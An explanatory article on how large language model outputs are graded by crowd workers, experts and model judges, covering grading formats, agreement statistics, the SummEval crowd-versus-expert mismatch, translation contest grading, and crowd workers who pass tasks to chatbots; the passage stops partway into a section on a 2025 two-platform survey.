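# Crowdsourced human evaluation of large language models: who the raters are, what they cost, and what automated judges miss

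## How people and models are used to grade answers

A large language model is a computer program, built from large amounts of text, that writes an answer to whatever a person types. Its developers need to know whether it answers better than a rival or its own last version, and for many kinds of question they can find out only if someone reads and grades the answers. In crowdsourced evaluation, a company or university pays or invites many ordinary people over the internet to do this. Developers now also prompt another language model to grade answers, and researchers call that model a model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge.

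Researchers who study text generation now use model judges more often than human graders. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. Model judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human grading fell from 51% to 43%.

Multiple-choice questions and questions with a numerical answer need neither a human nor a model as grader, because a program can check the answer against a key. A question such as "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" has many good answers and no key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE grade answers to such questions by counting the words and phrases they share with a reference answer. If the reference is "Boil it for six minutes, then cool it under the tap," an answer that replaces "six" with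 "sixteen" would produce a hard yolk, even though every other word matches. "Six minutes in bubbling water, followed by an ice bath" is good advice but shares only two words with the reference.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered such measures ineffective for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots. They also noted that users strongly prefer chat models to the raw models they are built on, a preference that hardly shows in scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

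### One grading job from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and wants to know whether the new version gives better answers than the old one.

The team starts by choosing prompts, the questions that both versions will answer. If it asks two hundred questions about eggs, it will learn little about how well the versions answer questions about bread. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for their test MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In their other project, Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like, so the questions are closer to real use, but the researchers can't control what they cover.

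Next, the team collects the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team's choice of which answers to keep can affect the results. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues generated 20 answers from each of four models and kept one good and one bad answer per model. GPT-4 ranked first on average because both its answers got middling marks, while the other models' answers ranged from very good to very poor. If the researchers had kept only each model's best answer, GPT-4 would have ranked lower.

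The instructions have to settle what "better" means, including whether a friendly tone counts, and whether raters should look up facts they are unsure of. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people graded long-form text and found that only about half gave any account of the guidelines. Different teams also use the same word to mean different things. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) looked at three studies in which model judges graded the "fluency" of summaries from one well-known dataset. One study left the word undefined, another made up its own definition, and the scales varied from 1–3 to 1–100.

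The team now recruits raters to grade the answers blind. Each rater sees "Answer A" and "Answer B" with no sign of which version wrote which. A program shuffles the order for every pair because people can favour whichever answer they read first. Some researchers hide more information. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters graded 100 pieces of writing without seeing the model's name, any automatic score or each other's grades. Teams may also mix in a few items whose correct grade they already know, to catch raters who are not paying attention.

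Several people usually grade each item, and the team has to combine their judgements. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, three was the most common number of raters, and majority vote was the most common way to settle disagreements, ahead of averaging and discussion. The combined result, called an aggregated label, loses information. A 2–1 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label, and marks of 4, 4 and 1 average to a 3 that nobody gave. With a larger panel, researchers can study how raters disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, enough to distinguish the pairs on which people agree from those on which they disagree.

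Last, the team reports its result and how uncertain it is. Suppose the company tested 170 prompts, the median number of graded samples in Mei and colleagues' papers, and the panel preferred the new version on 94 (55%). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true shares that would fit this result, is 48% to 63%. This includes 50%, so the two versions may well be equally good. A press release would say only that users prefer the new version, and researchers often leave out the uncertainty too. Only 9% of the papers reported statistics of this kind, and none of the researchers calculated beforehand how many items they would need.

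### Three formats, one answer

Here is an answer to the egg question:

> Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water. The cold water makes the shell harder, so it peels easily.

The timing is right. The explanation is wrong, because cold water stops the cooking and does nothing to harden the shell.

On a **rating scale**, a rater gives the answer a mark, perhaps 4 out of 5. This is quick, and marks are easy to average. But a 4 does not show what was wrong with the answer, which could be correct but badly written. Raters also use scales differently, so a strict rater may give a 3 where a generous one would give a 4. One remedy is to ask for a separate mark for each of several qualities, as the creative-writing researchers did with five 1–5 ratings. Many teams instead ask only for yes or no.

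In a **pairwise comparison**, the rater also sees a rival answer: "Boil it for ten minutes and eat it while it's hot." Ten minutes gives a hard yolk, so the first answer wins. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. But the verdict doesn't show how good either answer is. The winner here contains a false statement, and if both answers were terrible, one would still win unless the rater could declare a tie. A vote alone also doesn't show whether the win was narrow or wide, which is why the raters for *Artificial Hivemind* could mark a preference as strong or weak.

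The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of texts. Popp and colleagues had eight texts to grade, which makes 28 pairs. Their participants needed an average of 61 minutes to compare all the pairs, compared with 26 minutes to rate the texts one by one, and three of the five people who did the comparisons found them tedious or exhausting. When there are dozens of models, researchers collect only some of the possible comparisons and use a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into one score per model.

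In **span annotation**, the rater marks the exact words that are wrong, here "makes the shell harder". The format comes from the grading of translations. The instructions for *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for that work, define minor errors as problems of style, grammar or word choice, and major errors as those that change the meaning or make it hard to follow. Raters add a special mark at the end of a sentence if the translator left something out. Of the three formats, this is the most useful to a developer who wants to fix the model, but the number of errors is a poor guide to an answer's overall quality, since an answer like "Boil the egg until it is done" contains nothing false but is useless.

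For that reason, some teams ask for an overall score too. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a method where raters mark errors, say how serious each one is, and then score the whole translation. It took 32% less time than MQM, an established scheme in which trained experts also sort every error by type, and raters agreed with each other more. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone were worse than the combination of marking and scoring.

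The grading format can change how models rank. Popp and colleagues had people grade the same texts in four formats, including ratings and pairwise comparison. GPT-4 came first in all four, but the order of the models below it varied. Only five people used each format, so some of the variation may come from differences between the graders.

### Who the raters are

A **crowd worker** is someone researchers recruit online, usually through a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and pay per task. Researchers can recruit many of them at short notice, but crowd workers are not specialists, and a flat fee per task rewards hurrying.

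**Volunteers** are unpaid, so they need another reason to take part. On Chatbot Arena, they get to try two anonymous chatbots at once and learn their names after voting. Volunteers are also self-selected, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may differ from people who use one for a practical task, such as writing a letter to the council.

**Experts** are raters who know the subject. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, James (2026) considers them often essential for material such as legal text, where others misread the concepts. For simpler tasks, he says, the combined labels of several non-experts can be highly reliable. Experts also disagree with each other, and those with the same training may agree closely because they share the same blind spots. Half of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that described their raters called them experts, but that was the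 researchers' own description, and in 13% the raters included the researchers themselves.

A **native speaker** knows what sounds natural in a language and often what is polite or normal where people speak it. Native speakers may also be crowd workers, volunteers or professors of linguistics. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing machine translation into two Namibian dialects, calls for five to ten volunteer native speakers per dialect to grade each item, rather than relying on one or two academics, because ordinary users are expected to notice failures of meaning and fluency that automatic measures miss. It also calls for an academic or two as a cross-check where possible.

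### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a particular prompt. Zheng and colleagues published the prompts they wrote for GPT-4. In the one for pairwise comparison, they tell the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to let the order or length of the answers influence it. The user's question and the two answers follow, with labels marking where each answer begins and ends.

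The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. This fixed format lets a simple program extract the verdicts from thousands of replies. In another version of the prompt, the judge sees a single answer and scores it from 1 to 10. For maths questions, the researchers could add a correct solution for the judge to compare against.

Model judges are fairly well suited to comparing pairs of answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites evidence that they agree with people more when comparing two answers than when giving scores. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to be less stable, because a different judge model may score everything higher or lower while still picking the same answers.

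A developer who uses a model as the judge doesn't have to recruit or train raters or pay them by the hour, and can run thousands of judgements at the same time. To grade politeness instead of accuracy, the developer rewrites a few lines of the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the practice but accept that it generally costs less than human labour. They are more doubtful about the explanations model judges give. These read well, but the studies that praised them had not checked whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Model judges also have biases, such as favouring long answers.

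Developers use the same kinds of judgement from people and models to train new models to give answers that graders prefer. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that pairwise comparison is the most common format for model judges in training too.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Whether grades can be trusted depends partly on how far two raters agree when they grade the same answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which they give the same judgement, but it overstates how reliable the raters are.

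Suppose two people label 100 answers "good" or "bad" and agree on 80. Each of them calls 70% of the answers good. If both had handed out labels at random at that rate, they would both have said "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both said "bad" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. So they would have agreed 58% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $P_o$, subtracts the chance agreement $P_e$, and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

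$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these two raters got about halfway. If they again agreed on 80 answers but each called 90% of all the answers good, chance agreement would rise to 82% and kappa would fall to −0.11. The two raters would never have called the same answer bad, so their 80% agreement would be worthless for finding bad answers. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is very common, and James recommends checking how often raters used each label before drawing strong conclusions from it.

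Kappa works for two raters who label every item. Crowds are rarely so tidy, since fifty people may each grade a different handful. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with missing grades. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from all the raters' pooled labels. In the first example, the raters disagreed on 20% of the answers, and two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 would differ 42.2% of the time, so alpha is about 0.53. Kappa and alpha are close here because both raters said "good" equally often. Alpha can also count some disagreements more heavily than others, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5.

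Many social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.8. These cut-offs make less sense for matters of taste, because two people who disagree about whether a joke is funny may both have followed the instructions.

Span annotation needs a different measure of agreement because raters choose which words to mark. James describes a common method that treats one rater's marks as correct and scores the other's against them. If the method requires exact matches, "makes the shell harder" and "the shell harder" count as a complete miss.

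All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether the grades would come out much the same if someone repeated the work. Validity is whether the grades measure what they are supposed to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers, one with readings that vary by 0.1 °C and the other by 0.4 °C. The steadier thermometer is more reliable, but if someone printed its scale two degrees too high, its readings will be consistently wrong.

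Graders can all make the same mistake. Suppose everyone on a panel believes that cold water hardens eggshells. They will agree perfectly and give full marks to an answer that repeats this false claim. Adding a hundred more graders with the same belief would not help. Someone has to check the grades against an outside standard, such as a cookery book or a food scientist. Reliability still matters because researchers need consistent labels before they can show that the labels are valid, as Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*.

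The outside standard for a model judge is usually a set of human grades. Yang and colleagues found that researchers explicitly checked a model judge against people in only 16% of the 2025 papers. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that even a close match proves less than it seems to if the human grades were poor.

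## News summaries graded by crowd workers, experts and a model

Researchers can test how much grades depend on who gives them by having two panels grade the same texts. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) did this with news summaries in *SummEval*. They took 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected a summary of every article from each of 16 computer systems. Five crowd workers and three experts then scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Coherence means that the sentences form an organised whole, consistency that the article supports every statement, fluency that each sentence is well formed, and relevance that the summary keeps what matters and leaves out the rest.

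The researchers recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They accepted only people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, and set the pay to average $12 an hour. Two of the three experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts also did a second round, in which they reviewed scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's. They could see each other's scores and discussed contested cases.

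Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts after their first round, so the crowd looked more reliable at that point. The second round raised the experts' alpha to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each panel's scores for every summary and found that the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together exactly, but here a high score from the crowd was almost no guide to the experts' score.

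Three summaries of one article, about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover at Buckingham Palace, give an idea of how the panels differed:

| Summary | Panel | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
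| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but has it "caught on camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts marked the summaries down on the qualities where they were faulty. The crowd workers rated the summary with the false statement higher for consistency than the accurate but repetitive one. Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' scores for the rest of their analysis.

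### A model judge that agrees with one panel

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had model judges score the same summaries and compared their scores with each panel's separately. The judges were six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest has 32 billion. Each prompt contained the article, one summary and the definition of one quality, and asked for a single digit. Narayanan calculated each score as the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. If a model gave 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each, the summary would score 3.5.

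For the largest judge, the correlations were:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would probably keep this judge after checking its scores against the experts' but reject it after checking the same scores against the crowd's.

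Larger models agreed more closely with the experts but not with the crowd. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion parameters that Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size. Even the largest judge fell well short of a single expert, whose scores correlate at 0.76 with the average of the other two. That figure overstates how closely the experts agreed independently, because they had seen each other's scores before settling on their own.

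### Why noise does not explain the crowd's scores

One crowd worker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four (last column of the table), so the workers were not clicking at random, which would have produced a correlation near zero.

Researchers who suspect that noisy grades are hiding a real relationship often correct for it. They divide the correlation $r$ by the square root of the panel's reliability $R$, which runs from 0 to 1. For coherence, the reliability of the crowd's average score is 0.83, slightly better than the experts' 0.79, so the correction barely changes the judge's correlation with the crowd:

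$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{R}} = \frac{0.030}{\sqrt{0.83}} \approx 0.033$$

Both panels therefore pass the usual safeguard, which can only detect inconsistent graders. These graders were consistent, but they were scoring something other than what the experts scored.

To find out what that was, Narayanan calculated eta squared ($\eta^2$), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups of summaries. It would be 1 if all the summaries within each group had the same score and only the groups differed. Even random groups would explain a little of the variation, and 100 small groups would explain more than 16 large ones, so each figure needs to be compared with the one expected by chance.

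| Scores from | Share explained by which system wrote the summary | Share explained by which article it summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Crowd | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Largest judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The crowd workers' scores did not detectably depend on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. Using them to pick the best system, which is what most people want such scores for, would have been no better than choosing at random. The workers did tend to score the summaries of some articles higher than those of others, whichever system wrote them.

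A reliability of 0.83 means that about 83% of the variation in the crowd's averages is shared among the workers. The article accounts for only 11% to 16% of the variation, including about 6% due to chance, so most of what the workers agreed about is still unexplained.

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression affects every separate score. There is good evidence that the crowd had one. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) treated the four qualities as if they were four raters and calculated the alpha between each pair. It averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts, so the workers came close to scoring a single quality four times. If that had been overall quality, the crowd's overall average should have followed the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of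 only 0.07 between the two.

The workers' scores also barely correlated with summary length (between −0.01 and 0.09). The judge's scores did depend on length, but after Narayanan removed that effect, the share of their variation explained by which system wrote the summary fell only from 0.40 to 0.37. A weak judge doesn't explain the mismatch with the crowd either, because the three experts' scores predicted the crowd's just as badly as the judge's did.

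A data error could also explain these results. If someone had stored the crowd's scores against the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with each other and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores wouldn't correlate with anything else. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing agreement figures that others had published, but this kind of error wouldn't change those figures. There is no direct evidence that it happened.

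Narayanan doesn't settle on a cause. The panels differed in both members and procedure, since only the experts had a second round, and the data can't separate the effects of the two. The data also can't show that the experts were right. The comparison covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. Narayanan considered 12 other datasets, but none would support the same summary-by-summary check. Some had only one pool of raters, and others came with only a single merged score, which hides this kind of disagreement.

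Haldar and colleagues also tried two other judges on SummEval, Google's Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.5. The alpha between these judges and the experts was between 0.47 and 0.65 on coherence, consistency and relevance. Between the crowd workers and the experts, it was 0.02, −0.35 and 0.06, respectively. On relevance, both judges agreed with the experts more than one expert agreed with the other two (0.42).

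Fluency was different, with an alpha against the experts of −0.19 for Qwen and −0.38 for Gemma, the latter nearly as bad as the crowd's −0.39. The typical expert score was 5 on 86% of summaries, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts on only 13%. The judges' instructions may partly explain this, since they called for text without formatting problems and the summaries in the dataset are all in lower case. Both judges still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, but they scored more harshly, which alpha penalises and a correlation does not. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had already found that three other judges gave unstable fluency scores when run three times on the same summaries.

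### Earlier comparisons of crowds and experts

Some crowd workers hardly read what they grade. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers to score short stories from 1 to 5. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote others from the same 200 prompts. Amazon's timer recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker because the worker had opened many tasks at once. The median gap between submissions was 13 seconds. When the researchers dropped everyone with a median under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of their ratings on average.

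The teachers rated the human stories clearly higher than GPT-2's, with averages of 3.8 and 2.5 for relevance to the prompt and 4.4 and 3.7 for coherence. They scored the two about equally on grammar, which is reasonable because GPT-2's sentences were grammatical even though they strayed from the subject.

The workers gave GPT-2's stories 3.4 for relevance. Karpinska and colleagues had three groups of workers grade the human stories, each on a different day and with the same entry requirements, and the averages were 3.7, 3.7 and 3.5. A team that used only the third group would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people do.

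Yet workers recruited under the same rules did much better when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, giving the human stories 3.5 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.7. This suggests that many of them could see the difference but had no fixed idea of what a 3 or a 4 should mean. The teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and most workers grade only one or two. Poor calibration can't fully explain SummEval's results, because its crowd workers saw summaries in sets of five, each including the article's reference summary.

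Crowd workers may need training. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five passages each, drawn from stories, news articles and recipes, and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Accuracy was 57.9% when the human passages were mixed with GPT-2's writing and 49.9%, no better than chance, when they were mixed with the larger GPT-3's. Workers mostly explained their choices by spelling, grammar and style, and they cited the same features as evidence of both human and machine authorship.

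The researchers then tried three kinds of short training on another 1,170 workers. The most effective, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy to about 55%. No experts took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have done better. It also measured whether people could tell if a human or a machine wrote a passage, and a passage can sound human and still be wrong.

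A fairer test of graders is to plant errors and see who finds them. *LongEval* (2023) did this with summaries while recruiting raters. Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Master's" qualification got 62% of the yes-or-no judgements right, while freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, got 90%. The freelancers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers.

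In translation, the choice of raters changed which systems ranked highest. Researchers enter their translation systems in a yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and people grade the results. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators regrade leading entries from 2020, with some human translations mixed in anonymously. The translators used MQM, the scheme in which experts mark every error and sort it by type. The penalty was usually 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Six translators worked on each pair of languages, and three of them graded each passage.

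For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference version and ranked a professional human translation last of nine. The professional translators ranked the two human translations first and second, with 3.4 and 3.6 error points per passage, while the best machine system had 5.0. Across all the systems, the two groups' rankings were negatively correlated.

The crowd and the translators had used different methods, so Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and another six professionals rate translations on a simple 0-to-6 scale. The professionals again ranked every human translation above every machine in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh of ten. Part of the gap may be due to three professionals scoring each passage but only one crowd worker. Still, this is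 better evidence than SummEval offers that the gap depends on who the raters are and not only on the method they use.

Linguists had deliberately reworded one of the English-to-German human translations as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human versions, while the crowd ranked it fifth of ten. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. But graders with a background in the subject can evidently mark down a reworded translation too, since WMT's original graders for this language pair were researchers and translators, and they had ranked this one last.

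Five years before Narayanan's experiment, Freitag and colleagues also found that almost all the automatic measures they tested produced rankings closer to the professionals' than WMT's own human scores did.

### How the translation contest collects grades now

WMT has since turned to professionals, who graded about half of the contest's 30 language pairs in 2025. They used MQM for two of these pairs and error span annotation (ESA), the quicker alternative, for the rest, according to Kocmi (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Even within these pairs, the organisers couldn't afford to have people grade every system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that they used automatic scores to choose which systems people would grade, typically 18 per pair. The automatic ranking was final for the other systems.

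For 2026, WMT (2026) specifies a new version, contrastive ESA, in which a rater sees several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) designed it, in *Contrastive ESA*, because rating translations one at a time produces noisy scores and makes raters reread the same source text. Seeing an error in one translation also helps a rater notice the same error in the next. Raters score from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a description of what each range means. A score between 45 and 60, for example, means that the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

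The researchers tested this with professional translators on English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and one human. Showing three translations on the screen instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. Having a stronger translation on the same screen biased scores only very slightly. Raters who saw three at a time gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 83.2, a system called Algharb 82.6 and the human translator 81.3. In Freitag and colleagues' study of the 2020 systems, no machine came close to the human translations.

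*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes ORBIT, a family of model-based graders. The best version finds translation errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

Professional grades still depend on the method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) criticises ESA and MQM for giving accuracy too much weight relative to naturalness. The researchers calculated MQM scores from three sets of annotations: WMT's own, a new set made with ESA, and one made with their own method. A human translation came first in one ranking, Claude 3.5 in another and a system called Dubformer in the third.

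## Crowd workers who hand their tasks to a chatbot

The crowd workers in SummEval and in Karpinska and colleagues' story experiment graded before ChatGPT existed, so any careless answers were their own. Researchers have long dealt with careless workers and have some good remedies. But most of these work only if workers make their mistakes independently, which isn't the case when they get their answers from the same chatbot.

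### Why several workers can match an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already done and collected ten answers for each item. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and scored how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions each expressed. A single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did, but the average of four workers did about as well as one expert, except on fear, where even ten workers fell short. In another task, workers chose which of three senses the word "president" had in a passage. The majority disagreed with the experts' key on only one of 177 passages, where the key had wrongly labelled a president of Egypt as the head of a company.

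Combining answers works because careless mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five workers judge whether an answer is good or bad, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

So five mediocre workers give a majority that is right about 84% of the time.

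Suppose two of the five paste the task into the same chatbot, which gives both of them the same answer and is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right only 78% of the time. If a third worker does it too, the majority is always the chatbot's answer, whatever the other two say. Accuracy falls to 70%, which the team could have had by paying one worker instead of five.

If the workers used a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their labels would be better than those of five honest workers. But the team could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money. And if the team wanted human labels to check a model judge, it would unknowingly be comparing one model with another.

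### Filters, test questions and weighted votes

Most teams start by screening workers. They admit only people with a high approval rate on earlier tasks, discard answers that arrive impossibly fast, and add attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the third option.

Snow and colleagues used test questions with known answers to decide how much each worker's vote should count. In the simplest version of their method, a worker who is right with probability $p$ gets a weight of

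$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Using natural logarithms, the weight is 2.20 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who guesses between two labels. The 90% worker therefore outvotes two 70% workers who disagree with her. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one. The researchers used a fuller version that also accounts for workers who say "yes" too readily. It raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

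Often a team has no known answers. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the correct labels and each worker's error rates at the same time, from nothing but the workers' answers. A simpler relative is MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. They assume that a worker either tries, and then gives the correct label, or picks a label out of habit without regard to the item. For each worker, the program has to estimate how often they try and what their habit is:

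1. It starts with random guesses about every worker.
2. It uses these guesses to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
3. It uses those probabilities to update its estimates of the workers. Someone whose answers keep matching the probable labels gains trust, while someone who gives the same answer to everything loses it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps 50 times, then does the whole thing again from 99 other starting points and keeps the estimates that best fit the data.

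Suppose the program estimates that one worker, Ana, tries on 80% of items and otherwise picks "good" or "bad" at random, while two others, Ben and Cal, try on only 10% and otherwise click "good". Ana then rates an answer bad, and Ben and Cal rate it good.

If the answer is bad, Ana would say so with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it is good, she would call it bad with a probability of 0.1. Her vote favours "bad" by 9 to 1. Ben would very likely click "good" either way (with a probability of 0.9 if the answer is bad and 1 if it is good), so his vote and Cal's each multiply those odds by only 0.9. The combined odds are 9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7.3 to 1, which makes "bad" 88% probable despite the 2–1 vote for "good".

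On two of Snow and colleagues' tasks, MACE recovered 93% and 94% of the correct labels, compared with 90% and 93% for majority voting. These gains are small, but most of the workers were already good. When Hovy and colleagues left the least certain tenth of the items unlabelled, accuracy rose to 95% and 97%.

None of this helps much against three workers who use the same chatbot. They agree on almost every item, and their answers vary sensibly between items, so MACE would probably give them the highest reliability scores and the two honest workers the lowest. They would also pass most test questions.

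Researchers still rely on these remedies. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers guess from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. They required an approval rate above 95% and at least five seconds per task, and they discarded about 30% of the answers. For each batch, they removed the worker with the lowest MACE score and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this until it reached 0.6. Removing the people who agree least with the others always raises agreement, whether or not their answers were bad, and the process has no natural stopping point. Hovy and colleagues had warned about something similar.

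The remaining workers had an average alpha of 0.68. Yet their combined labels matched those of four language models on only 36% of the tweets, fewer than the roughly 46% expected by chance. Yu and colleagues found mistakes in both sets of labels. Some labels misjudged how long people stayed put during COVID-19 lockdowns. Others described how long the tweet's author would stay at a particular place, such as a church, instead of in the city.

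### Early evidence from summaries

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 Mechanical Turk workers around June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. The researchers had trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for the same task before chatbots were common. It labelled between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The classifier labelled as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

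Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then ran the task on Prolific and, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. To see what would discourage chatbot use, they randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task. The estimated share using a model was 27.6% with no precautions, 24.0% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a chatbot, and 15.9% when they also showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text. A vaguer request for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect.

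The model-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did (40% versus 31%), but they were also much more alike, which matters to researchers studying how people differ. Workers' own reports were a poor guide to model use, since only 11 of the 31 people whom the most reliable checks caught admitted it.

These estimates are now more than three years old, and both chatbots and people's habits have changed a great deal since.

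### The same survey on two platforms

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. The survey took about five minutes and mixed multiple-choice and open-ended questions. All participants were in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. The researchers also tried a longer version and two measures against model use, each on only one platform.

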